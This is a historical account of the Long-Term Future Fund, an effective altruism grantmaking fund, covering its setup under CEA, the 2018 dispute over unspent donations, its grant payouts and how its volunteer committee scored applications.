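# The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017–2021: governance, grant writeups and controversies

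## The fund and the institutions around it

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and granted them to people and organisations working to improve the long-run future, above all by reducing risks from artificial intelligence. It opened at the end of February 2017 as one of four funds on EA Funds, a donation platform. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in Britain and the United States, took the platform from concept to launch in less than a month. By the time the LTFF closed, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, by EA Funds' count. A successor with a tighter focus on AI, the Transformative AI Fund, opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's donor page *Effective Altruism Funds*.

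### Why people gave to the long-run future

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with the resources available. Its donors tend to choose a problem, which they call a cause area, before looking for a charity. Giving What We Can's *Introducing EA Funds* lists the usual tests for a problem: it should affect many people or animals, there should be good evidence about what works, and too few others should already be supporting work on it.

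Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Its proponents argue that far more people could live in the future than are alive today, and that extinction would prevent all of those future lives, so even a small reduction in its probability could be very valuable. A malaria charity can count the nets it hands out, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a grant helped prevent extinction. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund therefore had little to go on except the reasoning behind each grant and the people who did the reasoning, which is a large part of why both caused so much argument later.

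AI became a main focus of longtermist giving because it looked both dangerous and neglected. The worry is that a system more capable than people might pursue aims its makers never intended, when nobody could stop it. Research on preventing this is called AI alignment. Alex Zhu, one of the fund's later managers, described a version of this worry in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the public report on that spring's grants. Zhu wrote that competing developers have a motive to convince themselves that their systems are safe, and that if AI abilities rise fast enough, a single rogue system could lead to human extinction.

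The Long-Term Future Fund's departing managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few other funders were making grants in AI safety in 2017. Small donors had started giving early. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom EA donors consulted, had been steering people towards AI risk before the big foundations took it up. He argued that early money could start time-sensitive projects. The fund never limited itself to AI. Its spring 2019 grants included one for a meeting on biological risks and several for forecasting.

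### The donor's bargain

Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared the new funds to mutual funds. To give well, a donor has to work out which problem matters most, which kind of work makes progress on it, which charities do that work best, and which of those charities need money that nobody else is about to supply. The choice of problem depends heavily on a person's values, so donors made that choice themselves. They left the judgments about charities and funding gaps to a fund manager, because judging charities takes time and contacts, and judging their funding gaps takes up-to-date knowledge of what the large funders intend.

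The four original funds covered global health and development, animal welfare, the long-term future, and building the effective altruism community. Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, a research group that recommends global health charities, managed the global health and development fund, and Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy managed the animal welfare fund. Nick Beckstead, also of Open Philanthropy, managed the other two. Vaughan's launch post still called the long-term future the "Far Future".

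Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder in effective altruism, and the Long-Term Future Fund was tiny by comparison. EA Funds' *Why donate to Effective Altruism Funds?* put Open Philanthropy's available money at around $10 billion and its 2016 grants at around $100 million. The Long-Term Future Fund had taken in $118,342 by April 2017, according to an EA Funds progress update (2017).

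CEA deliberately drew every manager from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and justified this with an argument borrowed from Shulman. If a manager found nothing better to fund than the groups Open Philanthropy already supported, the manager could give the pooled money to one of them, and Open Philanthropy could cut its own grant by the same amount. The donor would then in effect have given to Open Philanthropy, and the gift would eventually fund whatever Open Philanthropy bought with its last dollar. Open Philanthropy's "very tentative, unstable guess" was that its last dollar would do more good than a gift to GiveWell's top charities. If that was right, a donor who would otherwise have given to those charities would be unlikely to do less good by giving through a manager instead.

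The last-dollar argument offered donors a weaker guarantee than it seemed to. At its 2016 rate of giving, Open Philanthropy would take a century to spend $10 billion. Its grants were growing quickly, but it probably would not spend its last dollar for decades, by which time opportunities might be worse or its leaders might have other priorities. CEA conceded within two months that its launch post had not made this risk clear enough. Vaughan also quoted a commenter called Larks, who asked when the money would ever go anywhere different if the same people directed both pots of money. The last-dollar argument does not resolve that objection and only gives donors a reason to accept the lack of a difference.

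It also considered only the donor's side. For applicants, a pooled fund meant one place to apply, and one refusal could end a project. A commenter on the April 2017 update who raised money for projects complained that donors were gathering around the funds, which left nobody else to appeal to. The reply was that the more independent funders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will back a bad project. Both points seem partly right, and how much the complaint mattered depended on who else was funding small projects at the time.

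In *Introducing the EA Funds*, CEA hoped that the movement's donors would eventually act together as a "people's foundation" with influence like the Gates Foundation's, and that managers might one day compete for donors on the strength of their grants. In the meantime, donors gave if they trusted the manager and were free to give elsewhere if they didn't.

### From donation to payment

A donor went to the EA Funds website, chose how to split a gift among the four funds, made one payment and got one tax receipt. The payment went to CEA, which then legally owned the money. The arrangement most closely resembled a donor-advised fund, an account in which a donor gives money to a charity permanently but can still advise where it goes next. At EA Funds, the fund manager gave that advice instead of the donor. CEA preferred this arrangement to renting accounts from an outside provider because it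 expected lower fees and a smoother website.

CEA then held the money until the manager recommended a grant, which under Beckstead often took a long time. The manager was also responsible for vetting, which meant using interviews, references and past work to judge whether an applicant and a plan were good enough. From late 2018, a committee of unpaid volunteers took over this job and voted on applications.

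CEA reviewed each recommended grant before paying it. Sam Deere, who led EA Funds, wrote at the end of 2019 that CEA staff checked that the grant was within the fund's stated scope, was unlikely to do serious harm, and was lawful, which for a charity includes serving a proper charitable purpose. CEA's board of trustees then had to approve the grant. After CEA paid it, EA Funds published a report with the recipient, the amount and an explanation of why the manager had recommended it, which people around the fund call a writeup.

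The fund's early reports could be brief, as the writeup of its first grant shows. Andrew Critch asked for $50,000 to start the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which offered administrative and technical help to researchers studying threats to humanity's survival. Beckstead recommended $14,838.02, all the money the fund held, and found the rest from two other sources. The writeup explained how the idea had come up, what BERI was and why it deserved the money. One reason was that Beckstead knew Critch and believed Critch could make the project happen.

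Neither CEA nor the managers took a fee. Deere roughly estimated that each grant cost CEA about $750 in staff time and took another $2,000 to $4,000 worth of time from a team of four managers. The smallest grant of spring 2019 was $10,000. If his figures are about right, deciding on and paying a grant of that size took time worth between a quarter and a half of the grant, which gave the volunteer managers a reason to look for shortcuts.

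The managers recommended grants to CEA, which decided whether to make them. The managers often wrote as if the decision were theirs. The April 2019 writeups are full of phrases like "we are funding", and Zhu wrote of having "decided to fund" one applicant, although the managers could only ask CEA to pay. The same report lists 21 grants that CEA paid, totaling $875,150, and two that the managers had recommended but CEA had not approved. CEA also had the final say on who became a manager, and it kept the right to use its discretion if a manager resigned with money unspent or recommended something outside the fund's description.

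CEA could influence the fund's grantmaking without refusing grants. In the 2026 announcement of the fund's closure, its lead described coming to choose which grants to consider according to what CEA could comfortably handle, since grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics brought legal trouble or risks to CEA's reputation. That account describes recent years and may not apply to 2019, but the legal set-up that caused the friction was there from the start.

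Donors also noticed that the roles overlapped. In grantmaking, a conflict of interest is a personal, financial or work tie between a manager and an applicant that could bias the decision. Beckstead was a trustee of CEA while managing a community fund that could make grants to CEA. Beckstead also investigated a £2 million grant to CEA for Open Philanthropy, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page. CEA responded in 2017 by disclosing the tie. EA Funds began operating independently of CEA at the end of 2020 and merged back into it in 2025.

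### The neighbours

Two other sources of money for small projects appeared in the same year as the fund. One was EA Grants, which CEA ran itself and which usually gave less than $60,000 to individuals and start-up projects (Ross 2019, *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program*). The other was BERI, which became a funder as well as providing services to researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) records a grant to BERI of $403,890 that July, about 27 times the grant Beckstead had made to it from the fund.

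When Beckstead stepped down in 2018, the parting statement in CEA's *EA Funds* (2018) named EA Grants and BERI as funders with more time to give to new projects. But CEA managed EA Grants only part-time until December 2018, then did not hold the round it had told applicants to expect in early 2019. Anyone who had been counting on that round had another reason to try the Long-Term Future Fund, which opened for applications at about the same time.

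Many applicants to the fund and several of the people who evaluated them came from the rationality community, a network around the website LessWrong that is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area and overlaps with effective altruism. Two Berkeley organisations in that network received money from the fund. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the theory of AI alignment.

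Donors, applicants and managers used the EA Forum, a public discussion site run by CEA, to argue about the fund's spending. CEA also held the fund's money. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's later managers, posted the April 2019 writeups on the forum and answered questions about them, as EA Funds noted at the top of its own copy. The arguments began before the platform opened, when a commenter on CEA's first description of the idea worried about a charity with a "firehose of cash" funding start-ups whose founders were good friends of its staff. The commenter asked whether managers would publish detailed justifications, as GiveWell did, and how CEA would handle conflicts of interest in such a small community. A CEA staff member replied that managers would certainly have to report something, but that CEA had not yet worked out how much.

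## 2017 to mid-2018: one manager and unspent donations

Before he ran the Long-Term Future Fund, Nick Beckstead had spent several years doing very similar work. Besides working at Open Philanthropy, he advised a large private donor and managed the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund that others could join with a gift of $5,000 or more. Vaughan pointed to the group's early grants as evidence that Beckstead could spot good projects. The recipients included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge; the Future of Life Institute; Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities; and Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their wealth to charity. CEA described Beckstead's two new funds, which had no minimum gift, as a continuation of this work.

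CEA saw his day job as an advantage. Nobody knew how much donors would give, and a skilled manager might waste time on a tiny fund. Donors might also wait to see whether a fund grew big enough to deserve the manager's attention. Vaughan therefore picked people who already studied the field for a living and could allocate a small sum with little extra work. That was sensible for a fund of $100,000, but it meant the fund's first manager was chosen partly because he wouldn't need to spend much time on it.

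### What donors were told

The launch post gave donors several reasons to expect grants that Open Philanthropy would not make. Managers could back unusual or risky projects that might embarrass a large foundation. They could also move quickly, or make grants too small to justify seeking approval from Open Philanthropy's leaders. Tara Mac Aulay of CEA added in the comments that donors would get quarterly updates on the size of each fund and on any grants. CEA also hoped that Open Philanthropy staff would make up no more than half of the managers after a three-month trial.

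The fund's page described its purpose broadly, as supporting organisations that work on improving humanity's long-term prospects. A section on reasons not to donate warned donors who preferred established organisations that the manager had a record of funding newer ones, and that this was "likely to continue" as long as there were promising opportunities to do so. The page also warned that Open Philanthropy might fund many of the best opportunities itself, and quoted Beckstead on how much harder it had become to find neglected ones.

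The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said in its *CEA update, February 2017* (2017) that it would call the platform a success if feedback was positive and the four funds raised more than $1 million in the first quarter. By the April update, they had raised $672,925, including $250,000 from one person. CEA decided to continue anyway and said the donations had exceeded its expectations.

The Long-Term Future Fund's share was $118,342, with another $8,151 promised every month. Its only grant so far, just under $15,000 to BERI, had emptied the fund at the time. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest of BERI's request. Beckstead considered himself a natural first funder for a project like this, so he hadn't checked much whether anyone else would fund it. He expected to be able to see after a year or two how helpful BERI had been.

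This grant was close to what the launch post had advertised, with a manager willing to give a small sum to a new organisation before other funders did. The fund did not make another grant for more than a year.

### The quarrel over trust

The first long criticism, Hoffman's (2017) *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, appeared when the fund was less than two months old. It compared the movement to a three-year-old who has learned that stickers on a behaviour chart please her parents, and so covers the chart with stickers herself. More seriously, Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, described what he called a confidence game, meaning any arrangement in which people treat the trust they have already received as a reason to receive more, without showing results in between. He didn't think such arrangements had to be dishonest, and gave the American state pension as an example that many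 people are glad to have.

In Hoffman's account, GiveWell won its reputation by predicting how much good a charity would do per dollar, but as far as he could tell, it never checked whether its predictions came true. It judged its own success largely by how much money donors moved on its advice, which measures their trust in it. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and carried that reputation into areas where results are much harder to check. Now CEA was asking ordinary donors to entrust their money to Open Philanthropy's staff.

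He liked Beckstead and thought him a good person to trust with money, but he objected to how CEA brought donors to the fund. CEA drew people in with evidence about global poverty, then sent them to a page where one option was to let a foundation employee spend their money on the far future at his own discretion. In early April, Giving What We Can was recommending EA Funds "as the highest impact option for donors", although CEA was still calling the platform an experiment. CEA admitted the contradiction that month, linked the recommendation to the arguments for it, and added that the funds would not be the best choice for everyone.

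Hoffman wanted CEA to argue openly for giving Beckstead the money. Vaughan replied that CEA had already done so. The fund's page listed the organisations Beckstead had funded and much of his writing, and the launch post had a section on his record. Hoffman conceded that the launch post was very clear and called the BERI grant promising. He still thought that someone who came to the movement for its experiments and audits would be surprised by where the money went.

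Vaughan was right that CEA had set out Beckstead's record, but a list of early grants showed only that he was willing to fund new organisations, not that the grants had done any good. Hoffman had complained about this lack of evidence, though almost nobody funding work on the long-run future could have provided it. One commenter suggested a more modest standard, saying that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had earned trust by publishing their reasoning and letting readers judge it. The Long-Term Future Fund could have met that standard, but it had published its reasons for only one grant.

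### What waiting cost

People began asking about the unspent money in September 2017, in a Facebook group for effective altruists. CEA replied that it hadn't had time to update the website. Henry Stanley, who had donated to EA Funds, raised the issue on the EA Forum in January 2018 and again that spring, when many British donors were deciding where to give before the tax year ended. He found from the platform's figures that the Long-Term Future Fund was holding $348,167, or 95% of everything it had received. The Animal Welfare Fund was holding only 18% and was about to make more grants.

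Stanley objected that money loses value to charities while it goes unspent. He cited a survey from the end of 2017 in which organisations in the movement said they discounted donations by an average of 12% a year, weighted by organisation size. At that rate, a dollar received next year is worth 88 cents today, and if the fund held $348,167 for a year, the eventual recipients would lose about $42,000 in value, nearly three times the BERI grant. The money was also held in cash, while American government bonds were paying about 1.7%, which would have earned roughly $6,000.

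The $42,000 is best read as a rough estimate of the value given up by waiting, not as money that anyone lost. The 12% rate reflects how impatient charities said they were, and people who live on donations are not neutral about whether donors should hurry. The weighting also gave large organisations more say than the small, new ones that donors expected the fund to support. Stanley himself found the rate surprisingly high, given how much cash Open Philanthropy had made available. Waiting can also be worthwhile if it leads to better grants: at 12%, a grant made a year late has to do about 14% more good than one made today. A manager could justify a delay by pointing to better grants ahead, but Beckstead had not pointed to any, and donors had no date by which to expect an answer.

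Stanley asked CEA to pay out regularly, perhaps every three months, to invest whatever it kept, and to be realistic about how much time the managers had. He also suggested that the fund could send money to the leading charities in its area by default until the manager had a better idea. Marek Duda, who was responsible for EA Funds at CEA, agreed that many of the complaints seemed valid. He said CEA was building a page that would show balances in near real time, and expected to publish more detail within a couple of weeks.

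### Beckstead's plan and Gaensbauer's complaint

Beckstead published an update in April 2018. He was a few months behind an unpublished schedule and now planned to recommend grants using up all the money by 1 July at the latest. After that he expected to make grants about once a year, or explain why he was holding on to the money. He expected to support mainly organisations he knew and had funded before. He would rarely give much thought to an unsolicited proposal unless someone he trusted strongly recommended it, and he sent people with small projects to EA Grants.

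On 22 July Evan Gaensbauer, a community member who had not donated to either of Beckstead's funds, compiled the whole history in a long post on the EA Forum. In April a CEA employee had told him to expect plans for more grants and more openness before July. Duda's post was due even sooner. Neither had appeared, and Gaensbauer concluded that CEA's estimates of when it would publish were unreliable.

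His other complaint was that Beckstead's plan to support established organisations contradicted the fund's page, where CEA had warned away donors who preferred such organisations. The applicants Beckstead turned away had no obvious alternative, since EA Grants was closed with no announced reopening date. Earlier that year, someone following one application had noticed that the expected opening date slipped by a month every month.

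Gaensbauer thought "neglect" was the right word because the other two managers also had demanding jobs and were doing better. In April, Elie Hassenfeld had paid $1.5 million to a charity that treats parasitic worm infections, and Lewis Bollard had paid $750,000 to animal groups over March and April. Gaensbauer advised people to stop giving to Beckstead's funds until CEA hired more managers or announced a proper plan.

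Beckstead replied in the comments that he had recently recommended grants that would use up all the remaining money, and that an influx of cryptocurrency donations in the preceding months had made the matter more urgent. He said the main reason for the long gap was that Open Philanthropy could make most of the grants he wanted, and he focused on it because it had far more money.

When the funds began, he hadn't known how much would go to new organisations and how much to established ones. He became more inclined to fund established groups because EA Grants had started up and because he met fewer new organisations that he wanted to prioritise than he had expected. Open Philanthropy's grants to established groups also grew faster than he had foreseen, which was a reason to fund other groups, but he didn't think it outweighed the other two reasons. He regretted that the fund's page said "likely"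 where "may" would have been more accurate, and said the warning was meant to tell donors about a risk. He did fund BERI and EA Sweden, which were both new organisations; EA Sweden had received about $83,000 from his other fund.

His reading of the page is defensible if you start with the description at the top, which doesn't mention new organisations. But donors had also read the launch post, which described unusual projects and very small grants. Together with a warning aimed at people who preferred established groups, that post gave donors good reason to expect what Gaensbauer expected.

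In the April update, Beckstead had explained why he avoided small projects. He lacked the time to vet them, and he worried more about doing damage than about wasting money. A poor project might represent important ideas badly, fail but linger for years so that nobody started a better one, or cause some other harm. One commenter called this hubris, arguing that insiders seemed to believe only they could judge such things, and that a manager without the time could hire somebody or hand over the fund.

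The risk that a failed project will keep out a better one seems real to me in a movement this small, where a second group is unlikely to start up next to the first. But a lack of time to vet strangers only explains why Beckstead didn't fund strangers. He already knew the organisations he planned to fund, and their grants needed much less investigation, yet donations for them also went unspent for over a year. The first reason he gave is a better explanation. The fund was a small addition to a much larger job, and each round of grants took significant attention whatever its size, so he saved them up.

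A commenter who looked through Open Philanthropy's grants database concluded that the fund wasn't needed. Since it opened, Beckstead had investigated Open Philanthropy grants of $3.75 million to MIRI and $2.7 million to CEA. If he could get grants that large approved, the commenter reasoned, a smaller fund for the same purposes added little. Another commenter guessed that Bollard more often had ideas that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund, and so had more use for donors' money. That would explain why he and Beckstead, who had the same employer, treated their funds so differently.

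### The payment of August 2018

CEA paid the grants on 15 August. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) treats them as a single recommendation covering both of Beckstead's funds. The recipients included 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, and Founders Pledge, which Beckstead had backed early through the EA Giving Group.

| Organisation | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Community Fund |
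|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | – |
| CFAR | $174,021 | – |
| CEA | $162,537 | $56,061 |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | $75,818 |
| Founders Pledge | – | $393,939 |
| Total | $917,002 | $525,818 |

Together the two funds paid out $1,442,820. Gaensbauer had reported balances of over $1 million and almost $600,000, and another commenter noticed that the grants came to 10–15% less than the cash the funds had supposedly held at the end of March. CEA explained that the March figures included gifts it expected but had not received. Several of these turned out to be large donations that people had entered to test the system and never paid. This explains why the grants were lower than the March figures, and plausibly accounts for most of the difference. The exact effect is unclear because CEA didn't give amounts for the unpaid gifts or for the real donations that must have come in between March and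 August.

Stanley's $348,167 is harder to reconcile with a balance of over $1 million, since both figures are for roughly the same weeks. The cryptocurrency gifts may explain some of the difference. He was also relying on a website that CEA had been slow to update, so his figure was probably out of date when he published it, which would mean he understated his case. At a 12% discount rate, holding the $917,002 that the fund eventually paid out would cost about $110,000 a year.

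Beckstead suggested that the organisations use the grants to buy back their employees' time, for example by paying for childcare or better electronics. He thought they were much less short of money than before, and that this kind of spending would better reflect the value of their staff's time. They could instead raise salaries, or spend the money on something else if that seemed better. CEA planned to use its share from the Long-Term Future Fund for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities. Beckstead set the amounts roughly in proportion to the number of staff, then gave MIRI extra because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund than in the other fund. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's writeups for his views on each organisation.

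If these organisations were no longer short of money, a survey of how strongly charities prefer money sooner probably overstates how much the delay hurt them. But they were then also an odd choice for small donors. CEA's last-dollar argument had made such grants acceptable only if Open Philanthropy then gave the same organisations less. Suggesting childcare and electronics makes sense only if the grants added to what the organisations would otherwise have had. In that case, donors seem to have funded neither the unusual projects described in the launch post nor whatever Open Philanthropy would have funded with its last dollar.

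The reaction was bitter. In a comment that Gaensbauer posted anonymously on their behalf, one community member wondered whether the explanation was "a joke or a calculated insult", since it covered more than $1 million in one paragraph and four bullet points and looked like three minutes' work. A donor who had given to the Long-Term Future Fund every month for over a year, so that he didn't have to check each charity, said he would cancel his donations and might stop giving altogether. Others objected that an overstretched manager had sent money to CEA, where he was a trustee. CEA had disclosed his trusteeship from the start.

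People also disagreed about Beckstead's decision to rule out universities, which he made because he believed their regulations made it hard to spend money on saving time. An academic replied that some large European research grants pay for someone else to cover a researcher's teaching, which saves the researcher time, and suspected a bias in the movement against academia. The head of operations at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute backed Beckstead, noting that Oxford could not pay for its employees' childcare directly or raise their salaries so that they could afford it. The same person disclosed that the institute's largest donor was Open Philanthropy and that Beckstead had made that grant decision. Beckstead's reason appears true of Oxford but too broad as a rule for all universities.

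Beckstead also had defenders among the donors. One, who had previously worked for CEA, was grateful to leave the choice to someone who worked on such questions full-time among well-informed colleagues. Gaensbauer came to blame CEA more than Beckstead, whom he no longer held responsible for the misunderstanding. He didn't think the money was wasted, since donors choosing for themselves would probably have picked much the same charities. But they could have done so a year earlier, and they had paid into a fund so that the manager would find opportunities they couldn't.

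By then even Beckstead agreed that a manager with more time would be better, if CEA could find a qualified one. Some commenters doubted that many such people existed. Others wanted several managers for each area, so that an applicant would have more than one person to convince and donors could choose whom to trust. In October 2018 CEA replaced Beckstead with a committee.

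## October 2018 to March 2019: a new committee and how it chose grants

Beckstead told CEA in April 2018 that he was interested in stepping down, and CEA had been looking for a replacement since late May, two months before Gaensbauer's post. In its August statement, CEA admitted that it had expected managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy to easily find good projects that their employers were reluctant to fund, and that this hadn't always happened. It also worried that people from two institutions were making all the decisions, and it told donors who knew the community well that they might do better by choosing where to give themselves.

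Beckstead advised appointing people who couldn't make most of their grants through another funder. CEA wanted managers who were widely respected, had some experience of funding organisations on a moderate scale, and had time to make grants at least twice a year.

### Five volunteers and a timetable

On 27 October 2018, CEA announced a committee of five. Its chair, Matt Fallshaw, had co-founded Bellroy, a company that sells wallets, and had helped build and host the original LessWrong and EA Forum websites. At the time, he spent almost half his working time on projects at MIRI, whose board he had recently left, and he also advised BERI.

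Helen Toner worked on AI policy, and in early 2019 joined a new centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security. Oliver Habryka ran LessWrong. Alex Zhu had co-founded a business software company. Matt Wage worked in finance and was "earning to give", the movement's term for taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. He also joined the committee that took over Beckstead's other fund. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the Effective Altruism Foundation.

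Habryka later said that paying the managers would make little difference to any of them except perhaps Zhu, because the others were already donating whatever they earned above a certain level or working for much less than they could earn elsewhere.

CEA hoped five people would put more hours into each decision than one busy person could, publish longer explanations, and hear about projects through a wider set of contacts. It also wanted more people in the movement to learn how to make grants. The committee would recommend grants every November, February and June. CEA would review the timetable after the June 2019 round, but did not expect to go below two rounds a year. It called the arrangement a pilot, and described the global development fund, which Elie Hassenfeld still ran alone, as "something of a control group".

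The fixed dates were a change in CEA's position. In August it had still held that managers should give when they saw a good opportunity, because a good grant made late is usually better than a rushed one. That is reasonable if donors trust the manager to be looking for opportunities. After a year of unspent donations, many donors didn't have that trust, and fixed dates let them hold the managers to a schedule.

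Fallshaw had picked the team in consultation with Marek Duda, for their intelligence, knowledge and connections, among other things. A commenter called Dunja objected that none of them had a record as a researcher, although they would be judging research. Dunja argued that nobody would fund work on a vaccine just because they liked its goal and trusted the team. They would ask medical researchers whether the method could work and whether someone else had already tried it. Fallshaw answered that the committee would consult outside experts whenever it didn't know enough. Someone else pointed out that no university awards doctorates in safeguarding the long-term future. Dunja replied that the managers didn't need to be experts in everything, but should find a suitable reviewer for each proposal, as journal editors do.

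Dunja's model suits research proposals, where a specialist may spot a flaw that an enthusiast would miss. It is less useful for a summer school or a website, where the main uncertainty is often whether the organiser will do the job well. The committee kept the option of asking experts for advice but never promised a review of every research grant.

### Was there anything to fund?

Larks, who had asked in 2017 when the fund's money would go anywhere different, doubted that the new committee would solve the problem. In the 2018 edition of a yearly review of AI safety research for donors, Larks argued that the fund's management must have come across plenty of possible grants in their ordinary work, and would have made them if the fund's bar had really been lower than Open Philanthropy's. On this view, the fund lacked projects that its manager was willing to back, and adding managers would not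 necessarily produce any. Larks acknowledged that a larger group might find more uncontroversial ideas.

One reader replied that a main purpose of the change was to find more ideas, and believed that the new managers, unlike Beckstead, had no large pool of other people's money that was easier to use than the fund's. Beckstead could use Open Philanthropy's money, so his inactivity at the fund is poor evidence about how many projects needed support.

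In a question session on the EA Forum on 20 December, the managers largely confirmed the point about other money (Long-Term Future Fund, 2018). The only other money Habryka controlled was the LessWrong budget, which he expected to overlap very little with the fund. Fallshaw and Wage also gave away their own earnings. One manager knew a couple of other funders who would take recommendations seriously, but had more direct control over this fund than over their money.

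By then the committee had completed its first round. It had opened applications only briefly, so that it could finish before December, when many people decide on their yearly donations. The payout report, the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), lists these grants:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | Second year of a summer school on AI safety | $21,000 |
| Ozzie Gooen | Online community for forecasting questions of interest to the movement | $20,000 |
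| Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco | Informal AI safety meeting during NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | about $4,500 |
| MIRI | Research on AI alignment | $40,000 |
| Ought | Applying ideas from AI alignment to practical problems | $10,000 |
| Total | | $95,500 |

More than 50 small projects had applied. The managers would have been interested in giving them about $250,000 in total, more than they had expected from such a short call for applications. They had about $120,000 to spend but left $24,500 unspent because they ran out of time to look into applications that seemed promising. Habryka estimated that he spent about 12 hours on the round.

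This is fairly strong evidence against a shortage of projects, at least by the managers' own standards. The three small projects received $45,500, less than a fifth of what the managers thought worth considering. But the round bears out CEA's August warning about rushed grants, since the wish to pay out by a certain date left too little time for vetting.

MIRI and Ought received more than half the money. The managers had judged that Ought was shorter of staff than of funds, and made the grant partly to show what kind of organisation they might support in future. A committee in a hurry will find it easier to fund groups it already knows, as Beckstead had done. The chair knew MIRI very well, and the managers did not state whether he had taken part in the decision to fund it.

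Each explanation was about a paragraph long. For the summer school, the managers cited its public materials and what some of them privately knew about the previous year's participants. They backed Gooen largely because he had built Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers. Donors learned more about each choice than they had in August, though they could check little of it.

From this one round, the managers estimated that they could find about $800,000 worth of small projects a year. They thought 40% of the money should go to such projects and 60% to established organisations, which implied total grants of about $2 million a year. They didn't all agree on the split; in December one manager expected to give 50–70% to larger organisations, while Habryka expected about half.

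A commenter on *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018), the forum version of the report, thought talk of how much money Open Philanthropy had was misleading people. The commenter said this money mostly went to organisations that were already fairly large or well established. How fast they could hire and grow often limited these organisations, whereas small, unproven projects probably lacked money, and lacked advisers too. The commenter put the funding gap for small and new projects at more than $1 million. Habryka basically agreed, but said that the fund, with its current structure, should give such projects no more than around $1 million. Beyond that, he wanted new funders to start up or the fund to change how it worked.

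### What the managers were looking for

In December, someone asked what criteria the managers used. Habryka replied that, like a venture capitalist, he would not score projects on a fixed scheme. He considered applicants' competence and past work, but would recommend a grant only if he expected the plan to work, given his own view of which problems mattered. He called this "model-driven granting" and expected to turn down capable people who were working from assumptions he didn't share.

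He saw two exceptions. If someone with a good record needed money mainly to have more freedom, he would ask how much difference that freedom would make to their work. He was also open to rewarding people for good work they had already done, since it is much easier to tell whether a project succeeded once it is over.

Habryka admitted that applicants would find it hard to predict what he would support. He accepted this because people who know the scoring rules start writing applications to score well, and because he thought he would learn more by making grants based on definite expectations and seeing whether they came true. Both reasons make sense for one person spending his own money, but a donor to the fund was relying on five people's views of the world, and the committee needed some way to combine them.

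### The $715,000 gift

On 17 January 2019 Habryka announced that applications for the second round were open until 7 February and that the Long-Term Future Fund had about $400,000 to give. The fund invited requests of between $10,000 and $100,000 from individuals and small teams. A grant could cover a few months studying an open problem in AI alignment, or a year testing an idea that might grow into an organisation.

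Then an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived. According to the notice extending the deadline, the fund now had roughly $1.2 million available, more than it had ever given away in total. Its grants up to then came to about $1.03 million, nearly all of it from Beckstead's last round. The managers didn't name the donor. A CEA employee who had no part in processing donations guessed that anyone giving so much to this fund would favour work on AI risk.

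The managers reopened applications for two weeks, until 24 February. They could now consider larger teams, new organisations seeking their first funding, and projects that would need support in later years. The manager who posted the notice was personally interested in requests above $100,000. Earlier applicants didn't have to do anything, but the same manager suggested they might want to ask for more.

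At $2 million a year, three rounds would each pay out about $670,000. The committee now had nearly twice that for a single round. It still had five members, who had other work to do, and it received almost 100 applications.

### Scores from −5 to +5

CEA had thought a committee's biggest risk was that its members would fail to agree or fall into bad habits as a group. It let each fund's team design its own procedure. According to the October announcement, this committee was considering approval voting, in which each voter marks every option they find acceptable. By the spring it was using a more elaborate procedure, which Habryka described in the comments on the fund's April recommendations (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

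The managers put every application into a spreadsheet with a column for each manager and each of the two advisers. Each person read the applications mostly on their own and entered a score from −5 (a bad idea) to +5 (a good one). Anyone with a conflict of interest abstained.

They then held a series of video calls to discuss every application that at least one person supported. They agreed who would interview an applicant or contact a referee, and discussed the results at the next meeting. Between calls, Habryka met managers and applicants individually to work through deeper disagreements, such as whether a whole line of work could succeed or how much the fund should give to individuals.

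People changed their scores a good deal as they discussed the applications. By the end, almost every application likely to receive a grant had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

Some managers were unhappy with the result, and Habryka shared their concern. He thought adding up scores encouraged too much consensus. The top-ranked applications were often ones that everybody thought were vaguely a good idea but nobody was necessarily excited about.

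### Giving each manager a budget

About halfway through the month of reviewing, the committee tried a different spreadsheet. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the total budget and how to spend 45%. Each manager mostly had discretion over the 15%, unless a colleague vetoed a grant. The committee then added up the proposals from the 45% lists until the money ran out.

An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose five managers have $200,000 to give and two of the applicants want $30,000 each, one for a careers workshop and one for an unusual piece of research. The managers score them like this:

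| Invented application | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers workshop | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +10 |
| Unusual research | +5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +3 |

If the committee adds up scores, the workshop wins easily, although nobody is more than mildly in favour. The research falls just short of the score that most successful applications reached, because Manager A's enthusiasm can't make up for four colleagues who are indifferent or slightly opposed.

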